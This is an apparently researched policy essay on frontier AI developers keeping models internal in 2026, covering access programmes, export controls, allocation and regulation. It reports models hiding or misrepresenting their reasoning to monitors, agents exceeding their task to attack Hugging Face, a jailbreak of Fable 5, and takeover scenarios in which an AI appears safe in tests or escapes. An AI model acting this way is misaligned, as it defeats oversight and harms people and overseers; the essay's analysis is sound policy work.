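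*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model. This is rare evidence from a developer that its unreleased model is ahead of the one it sells. The figures do not show how far ahead it is in practice, because perplexity here measures only pre-training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored nearly the same, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more useful. OpenAI may also have changed how it divides text into tokens, which would make the older models hard to compare with the newer ones. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement.

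### The Axios report of 24 November

Two days after Pachocki's post, Axios published *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than anything either company had released, and difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release these models safely.

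According to these sources, people at both companies were debating whether to stop releasing new frontier models and use them only internally. Some thought the technical problems could be solved, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. One worry was that the strongest models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading account of it, which makes them harder to monitor. Employees also told Mills they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

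Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic announced a policy of internal-only use. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back a model even if doing so put the company at a disadvantage. It gave the example of a recent model whose pre-training it had delayed to improve security.

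Two dozen sources are a lot for a story like this, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and Pachocki's figures also support the claim that the companies have stronger models inside. The size of the gap is much less certain, because "far more powerful" is vague, Axios did not name the sources, and alarmed employees have more reason than others to call a journalist. Mills also notes that the internal models had not surpassed human intellect in virtually every field, which is a higher bar than human-level AI.

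Anthropic's account of Model 2, which was ahead by only about a month of progress, covered events up to 15 July, more than four months before the Axios story. That may explain why the account and the description seem to conflict. At the recent pace, a developer gains about 5 points on Epoch AI's index in that time, and more if its research has sped up. But Anthropic released new models in the meantime, which would have closed part of the gap.

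Some people in the debate favour a compromise in which companies keep their strongest models but build products on them for business, science or mathematics. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes this as limiting outsiders to particular applications. A customer could then have the model work on a proof but couldn't use it for anything else. If a human-level system were offered this way, it would be hard to say when it had been released, because people could buy some of its work but nobody outside the company could use it for a whole job.

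### Why developers delayed

Safety was the most common reason developers gave in 2026. With Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, the companies feared what customers could do with the model, while with GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI was concerned about what the model might do by itself. Safeguards such as refusing hacking requests can prevent much of the misuse by customers while the model stays on sale, and both companies started selling comparable or restricted models within months. A model that exceeds its permissions is harder to fix this way, because the fault affects ordinary customers as well as criminals.

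No model in the table was kept inside because of cost alone. The leaked Mythos drafts come closest to showing such a case, but hacking was the main reason in the official account. None of these developers said they were following a government order, though an export-control order in June 2026 showed that governments can intervene. No company has said that it withheld a model to keep it from competitors, but this is weak evidence about motives, because a company with that motive could give safety as its reason.

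Release lag also does not include delays that happen before a model exists. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September would have postponed both the first internal use and the release of any model in training, leaving the time between them unchanged. Anthropic's delay to the pre-training of one model would have had the same effect. A company can therefore become much more cautious without its release lags getting longer.

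### The missing cases

An average of the known lags would be too low, because it leaves out models that haven't been released. Suppose a company releases three models after two, three and four months, and has kept a fourth inside for a year. The average for the released models is three months. Counting the fourth as twelve months raises the average to more than five, and it keeps rising every month that the model stays inside.

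A simple count of withheld models would mislead in the opposite direction, because developers discard many versions when a newer one is better or an experiment fails. These versions are not hidden breakthroughs. Their number is unknown, so it is impossible to say whether Model 2 is typical.

Developers also decide which of their internal models the public hears about. Outsiders learned of Model 2 because Anthropic described it in a risk report, and of the Olympiad model because OpenAI wanted to publicise its score. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing his figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Mowshowitz has urged Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures. Every model in the table comes from OpenAI or Anthropic, which reflects what those two companies disclose more than what Google, Meta and xAI have inside.

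The record is most reliable for models that companies eventually sold. It contains no example of a company admitting years later that it had kept its best system to itself, but a system that stayed secret would have no date in the table.

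## Who would be given access first, and who decides?

If a developer lets some outsiders use a human-level system before everyone can buy it, somebody has to choose them. Anthropic and OpenAI made such choices several times in 2026, at first mostly by themselves and from June with the US government involved. They wrote their rules mainly to keep hacking tools away from criminals. A human-level system might raise the same problem, and there might also not be enough of it for all the trustworthy people who want to use it.

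### Project Glasswing

Anthropic itself chose the first outside users of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many partners had already used the model for several weeks when Anthropic announced the project on 7 April, so the first outsiders got it well under 42 days after Anthropic's staff.

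Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, or about $2 million each if some 50 organisations shared it equally. After that, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software.

In return, partners had to use the model for defence. They could search their own code and open-source code for flaws, test finished programs without source code, and simulate attacks on their own systems. Anthropic expected them to share with each other what they learned, as far as they could, and promised a public report within 90 days.

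Some of the partners, including Google, compete with Anthropic. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to keep the model from competitors, it probably would not have given Google access. But Google is also an investor in Anthropic, and it could use the model only for security work, which reduced what it could gain for its own AI research.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. It looked for organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving the model. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial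 Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

By then the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but it had admitted about 200. If it kept adding 150 every eight weeks, it would reach 200,000 in about two centuries.

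### Applying for access

A developer can admit many more users if it lets them apply and checks them against fixed criteria. OpenAI relied on this method from early on. Under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, it verifies applicants' identities, and the model then refuses fewer of their security requests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows* describes the most permissive version at the time, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to verified professionals in a limited preview. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in grants for vetted security organisations, according to Dataconomy (2026).

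In June OpenAI began letting approved security companies use GPT-5.5 in the products and services they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). A small business could then benefit from the model through its security supplier without passing any checks itself.

OpenAI now has two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Adults can apply for Blue as individuals and use it for work such as analysing malware and checking code. Only organisations can apply for Red, which covers advanced testing and research into new flaws, though a few individuals have it as an exception. Users need Red and a further approval to use the most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber. With GPT-6.2 Astra, Blue users get the same refusals as everybody else.

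A contract or purchase doesn't guarantee access to Daybreak. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general. Reasonable reviewers could disagree about the last of these, which gives OpenAI a lot of discretion.

Anthropic moved to applications as well. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, which it introduced on 6 October:

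| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to attacks | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Simulated attacks, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Testing power grids, aircraft systems and payments between banks | 25 | None |

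Members of Project Glasswing move to the top tier. The US government helps Anthropic review every application for that tier, so the company no longer decides alone who gets in. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw anyone's access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

Both companies have similar arrangements for biology, where a model might help someone design a medicine or a weapon. In August 2025 OpenAI announced a special-access programme to give vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences a less restricted version of GPT-5. Anthropic has a Life Sciences Verification Program for its Mythos models.

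### One model in two forms

In June Anthropic began offering one underlying model as two products. Anybody could buy Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards that blocked or limited its help with hacking and some biology. Approved users could get Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer of these safeguards.

For most work the two forms perform nearly the same. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares the current pair on a test of scientific research, where Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. A developer can therefore sell almost everything a model can do and reserve a few dangerous abilities for users it trusts.

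The developer also decides which abilities to hold back. At launch, Fable 5 was designed to give worse answers about how to build powerful AI models, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI. One argument for this is safety, since faster AI research could be dangerous, but the restriction also denies rivals help with the work that a frontier developer values most. A company could sell a human-level system for law, accounting and engineering, and truthfully call it generally available, while keeping its full ability to do AI research for itself.

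The restricted form, Mythos 5.2, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 68% less than Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview. The approval requirement now excludes many users who could afford the model.

### Who gained and who was left out

All eleven launch partners of Project Glasswing are based in the United States. Nearly all are technology companies, and the only bank is the country's largest. The June expansion added other countries and industries, but it still favoured organisations whose software or services reach very large numbers of people. This was a sensible way to prevent the most harm when few organisations could be given access. A small hospital could benefit when its software supplier fixed a flaw, but it could not use the model to examine its own systems.

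Security companies had the most to lose from being denied access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that they used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models. A firm that an AI company turns down could lose customers to an approved competitor with less skilled staff.

Written criteria help smaller firms but still exclude some. A small testing company without the usual industry credentials can qualify for Anthropic's middle tier if it registered at least a year ago, has two testers with recognised certificates and can show recent work for a client. A highly skilled tester working alone cannot qualify, which is understandable because a criminal could claim to be one.

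Anthropic did not offer people outside cybersecurity direct access to Mythos Preview. It described the model as general-purpose, so a physicist or an engineer might have found it just as useful. A human-level system could be useful in every occupation, but a developer that treated it mainly as a security risk might again give it to security teams first.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 worldwide on 9 June. Amazon's researchers then used a jailbreak, a way of asking that gets round a model's safeguards, to get information from Fable 5 about how to carry out a cyberattack. Senior officials heard about the researchers' jailbreak.

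Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department on 12 June. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign national access to them. The requirement covered foreign nationals both in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees.

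Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. A ban on foreign users is hard to apply because many people use a model through other software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to check their internal tools, automated agents and any system that sends requests to the models. A Texas firm whose sales software used Fable, for example, would have to know whether a question came from a Canadian colleague.

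Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as asking the model to read particular code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique had found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company said it supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a clear and fair process. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the jailbreak, and the government did not publish its evidence.

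The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable. Restoring only Mythos 5 makes some sense if the government was worried about who was using the model, because it could check a short list of partners but not the whole public.

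On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, according to an Anthropic notice quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic had added safeguards against the technique that Amazon found, and customers regained access to Fable from 1 July, after 19 days without it. The new version passed some security questions to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Some users complained that it also refused basic biology questions and restricted ordinary programming.

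The order's legal basis was shaky. Mayer Brown points out that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked this power. A legal-technology company with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

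The rule about employees may matter most for a human-level system. Frontier developers employ many foreign researchers, so an order like this could stop some of the people who built the system from using it, even if the developer never meant to sell it. The government can therefore influence internal deployment as well as sales.

### GPT-5.6 and the executive order

Two weeks later, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

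About 20 companies got the preview on 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that the company had told the government about the partners' participation. But Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026).

OpenAI called its arrangement voluntary, and Fortune (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic, which had no choice. The difference was probably smaller in practice. OpenAI received the request while the government was still keeping Fable 5 off the market, so it had good reason to expect trouble if it refused. It said publicly that such a process should not become the default, because it kept the best tools from users, defenders and foreign partners. The wider release followed in July.

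Meanwhile, the government was working on a regular procedure for reviewing powerful models before release. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that invited developers to show the government these models. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that an earlier draft gave the government 90 days. The White House had put off a signing ceremony in May over worries about American competitiveness, and the final order allowed up to 30 days.

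The order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* says the three agencies would also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order expressly disclaimed any power to require licences for AI models. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export law to require a licence from Anthropic.

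The administration finished the voluntary framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration later refused to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

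The rules could be public even if the hacking tests stayed secret, since publishing the tests would help developers train their models to pass and might help hackers. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the framework. The White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small developer that doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether its next model will need a month's review.

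The White House accord of September has so far added no rules on access. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed on dates for hiring auditors and setting up internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Developers still choose their first users. The government can object by making a request that is hard to refuse or by issuing an export order, but no published rule specifies when it will.

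### Ways to share out a scarce system

Suppose a developer has the expensive human-level system from the earlier example, with computers that can run 640 AI workers around the clock at $570 an hour each. It keeps half for its own research and offers the other 320 to outsiders. They provide about 2.8 million hours of work a year, at a cost of $1.6 billion. The developer, or a government, could allocate those hours in several ways:

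| Rule | Who would get the hours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Highest price | Banks, law firms, drug companies | A few rich buyers could take everything |
| Vetting | Organisations that pass security checks | Too many may pass |
| Nationality | Citizens of the developer's country, perhaps of its allies | Citizenship says little about intentions |
| Public interest | Projects that promise the most benefit | Somebody has to compare very different benefits |
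| Lottery | Eligible applicants, by chance | Winners may have little use for it |
| Equal quotas | All eligible applicants | Each may get too little to be useful |

Selling to the highest bidder brings in money for more chips and gives the hours to people who expect to profit from them. But one company, JPMorganChase, could pay for all 320 workers with less than a tenth of the about $18 billion it budgeted for technology in 2025. A laboratory working on a disease of poor countries would lose the bidding, even if its work would save far more lives, because its patients couldn't pay.

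Vetting works well for limiting dangerous use, but if access were scarce and 200,000 organisations passed, the developer would still have to decide which came first. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed "differential access", which means giving defenders better tools than potential attackers can get, and giving them earlier. This is clearest in cybersecurity, where many defenders are easy to identify. It is much less clear who counts as a defender when the system can do nearly any job.

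The strict nationality rule in the June order shut out a British hospital engineer and allowed an American fraudster. A government might still prefer such a rule because it worries more about foreign intelligence services than about ordinary criminals, and because an American who misuses the system is easier to prosecute.

Anthropic mainly used a public-interest rule for Project Glasswing. It could compare a power company with a software supplier by estimating how many people an attack on each would affect. There is no common measure for comparing a cancer laboratory, a school system and a power grid. Whoever compared them would have great influence over which problems got solved first, and applicants would have an incentive to exaggerate.

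A lottery avoids these judgements. In 2020, the drug company Novartis used one to give children in countries that had not yet approved Zolgensma up to 100 free doses of the gene therapy, which cost about $2.1 million per dose. Patient groups objected to leaving a child's treatment to chance. A lottery for AI workers would be more defensible if it were limited to applicants who had already shown that they could use the system well, since other winners might waste thousands of hours of AI work.

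Equal quotas are fair, but each organisation gets little if many share the hours. Each would get about 14,000 hours a year if 200 organisations shared them, as much as seven full-time employees work, but only about 14 if 200,000 did.

A developer could combine the rules, for example by first excluding dangerous applicants, then reserving some hours for work of public interest and selling the rest. Anthropic did something similar in April, when it chose partners based on the harm they could prevent, checked their security and gave them credits so that price mattered less. But these rules apply only to the half that the developer offers to outsiders. Its decision to keep the other half would affect the public more than the choice between a lottery and an auction, and none of the access programmes of 2026 limited how much a company used its own model.

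### Guaranteed shares

Several proposals would reserve part of the system for people who might otherwise get none. In 2024 Sam Altman suggested "universal basic compute", under which everybody would own a share of a future model's computing power and could use it, sell it or donate it to something like cancer research.

The value of a universal share depends on how scarce the system is. Dividing the 320 workers' time among 340 million Americans would give each person about 30 seconds a year, worth less than $5. If the developer instead had 5 million cheap copies and offered half of them, each person would get about 64 hours. Universal shares therefore make much more sense when the system is plentiful. While it is scarce, people would gain more if the hours went to a few projects with widely shared benefits.

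Guaranteed access for universities would be easier to arrange. Since January 2024, the US National Science Foundation has run a pilot of a National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing, data and some access to companies' models. A federal task force had recommended $2.6 billion over six years for the full version. At $570 an hour, that would buy about as much work each year as 380 full-time employees do. That is little for all of American science, but it might be enough to test the system independently and try it on a few important problems.

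One objection is security. Universities are open and have many foreign students and staff, so a rule like the June order would exclude much of a typical laboratory. Researchers also want to publish, and their papers could reveal how the system works to rivals. Researchers could send questions to a system on the developer's computers without holding the weights, but the developer would then see their work, including any research that criticised it.

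The closest precedent for giving allied countries access is a rule on AI chips and model weights that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It gave 18 close partners nearly unrestricted access to American chips, limited access for most other countries and kept the chips from adversaries. The Trump administration chose not to enforce it. A similar scheme could guarantee allies some access to a human-level system.

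Allies might reasonably doubt such a promise, because the June order made no exception for them and took effect within hours. A country that wanted a dependable supply might ask to hold the weights itself, which would create another place to steal them from. *Fable's Return and Fallout* warns that countries left out would have a strong incentive to build their own models or turn to less restrictive suppliers. But if the United States shared the system freely to prevent this, it would give up some of the advantage that export controls are meant to protect.

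An independent body could manage the shares so that neither the developer nor a government had complete control. Anthropic has suggested one for large cybersecurity projects, with members from companies and the public sector. It could publish its criteria and hear appeals. Keeping it independent would be difficult. In February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to supply a model without limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A government in a similar dispute could press the body to cut off a critic or favour a friend, and large companies could fill it with their own experts.

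Guarantees of access would be easier to agree on before anybody has the system. While nobody knows which company or country will be first, each has some reason to want a share of whatever the winner builds. Once one company has the system, guaranteeing access to others would mean giving away something valuable for little in return. An early agreement would still need a clear test of when it applies.

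## Is it safer to keep such a system inside, and who oversees it there?

Keeping a human-level system inside the organisation that developed it would protect the public from customers who might misuse it. The developer's own staff could still misuse the system, and it could still cause harm by itself. Those dangers could be greater than if the system were released, because fewer outsiders would be able to notice them.

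### The case for delay

Suppose one user in a million would try to use the system for a serious attack. A product with 500 million users would have about 500 such people, while a company with 5,000 employees would probably have none. The company also knows who its employees are and can watch what they do.

Delay also gives defenders time to prepare. Software makers can use the system to find and fix flaws before attackers have access to it, as the partners in Project Glasswing did with Mythos Preview. But a flaw stays dangerous until the people running the software install the fix, and some take months. A few months would help much less against an engineered disease, because new vaccines and hospital equipment take longer to produce.

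OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki thinks the need for defensive systems is the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He says AI will have to secure infrastructure and protect against rogue agents, but warns that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). His argument supports giving defenders early access more than selling to everybody.

Keeping a system off the market also prevents rivals from distilling it into a copy that may lack the original's safeguards. It does not prevent theft of the weights, which are more valuable to a thief when nobody can buy the same ability. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists the measures needed to protect such a model, including computers cut off from the internet, strict limits on who can use it, and monitoring of insiders. These measures cost money and slow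 the work down, so a company racing its rivals has a reason to skimp on them.

### A danger that begins before release

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the summer of 2026, makes the case against delaying only the release. It concerns the danger that an AI takes over, either for its own ends or for a few people who control it. The argument runs as follows:

1. A developer puts an AI to work on AI research, where only its own staff can use it.
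2. That AI helps to build a more capable successor, and its goals largely determine the successor's goals.
3. The successor replaces it in research, and the cycle repeats.
4. Eventually the developer releases an AI that is able to take over. If it also wants to, it does.

By the fourth step, it is probably too late to rely on testing each model before release, even though the catastrophe comes after a release. An AI that can take over may also be able to appear safe in tests, or to outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back. Competition would push the company to release something so useful. If the company still refused, the AI might escape, or somebody might steal the weights. The author therefore thinks people should intervene when a developer first hands its research to an AI.

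In the story *AI 2027*, Agent-4 automates all of OpenBrain's research in late 2027 and builds Agent-5, which has the wrong goals. By December the leaders of the company and the government defer to Agent-5. A descendant of Agent-5 kills off humanity in 2030, long after the point when people could have stopped it.

A delayed release also leaves the public less time to react. Suppose a dangerous successor starts work inside the company *T* months after the first research AI does, and the public gets the first AI *L* months after its internal use began. Then

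warning time = *T* − *L*.

If *T* is six months and *L* is two, people have four months to see what the first AI can do before its successor starts work. If *L* is four months, they have two. If the AI makes research three times as fast, *T* falls to two months, and with the four-month lag people get the first AI two months after its successor has started work. Pistillo cites a May 2026 METR estimate that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

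The essay concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. Its effect over the next one to five years is unclear, and in the longer term it is likely, though not certain, to do harm. A company could try to keep a large gap permanently, so that defenders always had much better tools than attackers. This might even be the best policy against misuse, but it would be expensive, and one lapse in discipline would give an unprepared public a sudden jump in ability.

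The author thinks the biggest downside of release is plausibly that it would speed up rivals, which would bring dangerous systems sooner and shrink the leader's lead. The author guesses that the benefits of release still outweigh this, partly because a developer can block some of the system's help with frontier AI research, as Anthropic tried to do with Fable 5.

The author concludes that nobody should delay a release without also slowing development and internal use. If a model can automate nearly all AI research, the author would go further and have the company release it before using it for research at all. Giving access to only a few partners, as in Project Glasswing, would miss most of the benefit of a release.

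This last claim is doubtful for a model whose main danger is hacking. The people who maintain important software most needed Claude Mythos Preview, and many of them got it. The author would have released the model soon after training because the risk of it causing a global catastrophe seemed low, but smaller disasters matter too.

The argument is more convincing for a system that does AI research, but it depends on the public and governments using their warning well. The events of June 2026 give mixed evidence on whether they would. Within three days of Anthropic releasing Fable 5, the US government had learned of a weakness in it and issued its export-control order. The government responded that quickly because outsiders could test the model. But the order mainly restricted who could use the models, and did not stop Anthropic from developing better ones.

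### Harm during internal use

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that a powerful AI can harm the public without being sold. Somebody could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or it could pursue goals its developer did not intend. Most product testing happens before sale because most products are dangerous mainly to their customers, but testing an AI after months of internal use is too late to prevent harm during those months.

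The same model can also be more dangerous inside the company than outside it. Kwon and Casper note that developers often let their staff use versions trained to comply with any request. An internal model may be able to read the company's private code, change experimental software and start training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot can do.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 supports METR's view. OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned task and attacked another company during OpenAI's own testing, so a ban on selling the model would not have prevented the attack. Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Dario Amodei's warning that within six to 12 months, more capable agents that behaved like this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. No damage close to that scale has happened.

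METR recommends that developers forecast a model's abilities before training it, and test it for dangerous ones before their staff use it widely. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before internal use was a small step of this kind. Training is harder to undo than use, because a company can stop its staff from using a model, but somebody can steal the weights as long as the company keeps them.

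### Power in a few hands

Seizing control of a country has so far required the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, who could refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could do their work instead. AI systems might obey one leader rather than the law, or someone might train a secret loyalty into them that tests fail to find. A few people might also have sole access to abilities, such as military planning and hacking, that nobody else could match.

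Keeping the system inside gives one organisation sole access almost by definition. It also makes a secret loyalty harder to detect, because independent researchers cannot examine the model. A chief executive who wanted the system to spy on a regulator, for example, might need help only from the few employees who can change its instructions and delete the records.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that secrecy increases the dangers of losing control of AI and of concentrated power. Only the small group inside could look for faults in the system, and the many more scientists outside could not challenge a weak safety argument they had never seen.

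Releasing the system would help, but a developer with enough chips to run 5 million copies would still have far more power than a subscriber with one. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore also want developers to train AI to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders audit it for hidden loyalties, and give several independent bodies access to the strongest abilities. Several of these measures would work even if the system never went on sale.

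Openness also carries a risk, since METR grants that a model is somewhat safer from thieves if they do not know it exists. METR still asks companies to disclose their models' dangerous abilities and how they manage them, which they can do without publishing their methods.

### What American law covers

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, deals expressly with internal use. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Kwon and Casper, such a developer must:

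- publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight;
- review its risk assessments before it deploys a model or decides to "use it extensively internally";
- send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of internal-use risk every quarter;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger;
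- give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns.

The law also requires a developer to publish a report on each new frontier model before making it available to anyone else, so a system that never left the company would not need one. AI Futures Notes lists SB 53 among the laws that might widen the gap between internal and public models. The reporting rule makes that a fair worry, but AI Futures Notes overlooks the law's duties on internal use.

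Those duties are fairly weak. The law does not define "extensively", so a developer can argue that a model is still an experiment. The state receives summaries instead of test results and has no independent way to check them. The developer also decides which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. If AI made research three times as fast, the three months between summaries would cover nine months of ordinary progress.

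A company can also write one document for the state and follow another. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says Anthropic has already shown it will do this if necessary, because it wrote a framework for SB 53 alongside its own Responsible Scaling Policy.

New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same provisions on internal use. It allows only 72 hours for reporting incidents, and it requires large developers to register with the state and renew every two years, so officials know which companies to question. It has no equivalent protection for whistleblowers and covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Kwon and Casper read the act as it stood in January 2026. New York finalised it that spring, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

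No federal law fills the gaps. A Senate bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a developer's code and weights, but they would first have to know the system existed. The bill would ban deploying a model without complying, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer. A company could break the rules with an internal system for years before anyone found out.

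### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act doesn't clearly state whether it covers internal use. The answer depends on the distinction between an AI model and an AI system, which is a model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it do things.

The EU AI Act applies more clearly to AI systems kept inside a company than to general-purpose models kept inside. Article 2 covers companies that put an AI system into service in the EU, and Article 3 defines this to include supplying it "for own use". The act would therefore probably apply if a developer let its staff in Dublin use a system. It covers general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market, which sounds like selling them.

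Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, part of the explanatory text that guides how courts read the act, says that a model counts as placed on the market if a company builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model that automates research needs tools and computing, so it would nearly always be part of a system.

The same recital makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Whether this would exempt a human-level system kept for research is uncertain. A company that used the system to build models it sold would find it very hard to argue that the system was not essential to them, but a company that sold nothing would have a stronger case for the exception. Article 2(6) also exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think that speeding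 up the development of commercial models should not qualify for this exemption.

Kwon and Casper differ from Pistillo mainly in confidence. They draw on an earlier version of Pistillo's analysis and conclude that the act would apply to most general-purpose models in operational use inside a company. Pistillo favours the same reading in the May 2026 version but still calls the question open.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires a detailed report on a model's abilities and risks when a company places it on the market. Kwon and Casper say that, for an internal system, regulators would therefore mostly see only a high-level description of the company's safety process. But if internal use counts as placing the model on the market, as Recital 97 suggests, the company should have to submit the detailed report as well.

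The act also covers foreign companies if people use their system's output in the EU. But a developer that ran the system only in California, and shared neither access nor results with European staff, might escape the act entirely. Amendments in July 2026 postponed the act's duties for "high-risk" uses, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), but those duties are separate from the act's rules on general-purpose models.

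| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers internal use? | Yes | Yes, from 2027 | Probably, but untested |
| What officials receive | Quarterly summaries | Quarterly summaries | Safety framework, perhaps a detailed report |
| Public report on a system never sold | None | None | None in the provisions above |
| Main uncertainty | Meaning of "extensively" | Meaning of "extensively" | Meaning of "placed on the market" |

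### Proposals to limit development

In November 2026 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic proposed limits that would apply before anyone decided whether to sell a model. The proposals came within days of an Axios report that some employees at the two companies thought the newest models might be unsafe to release.

Pachocki went first, on 22 November, calling for developers to agree on a level of capability, measured partly by perplexity, that none of them will pass until they can understand and monitor their models better. He suggests, as one milestone, a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He expects AI to contribute to a burst of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, faster than monitoring is likely to improve. Free Press Journal reports that he also wants common standards for attacking a developer's safety arguments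 to find weaknesses before anyone uses a model.

Under this plan, a developer could not avoid the limit by keeping a system inside, because the limit applies to training. But a human-level system might never reach the limit, because perplexity does not measure whatever a developer adds after pre-training, such as the ability to reason step by step. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledges this problem and three others: developers test on different data, perplexity does not correspond to any useful task, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach.

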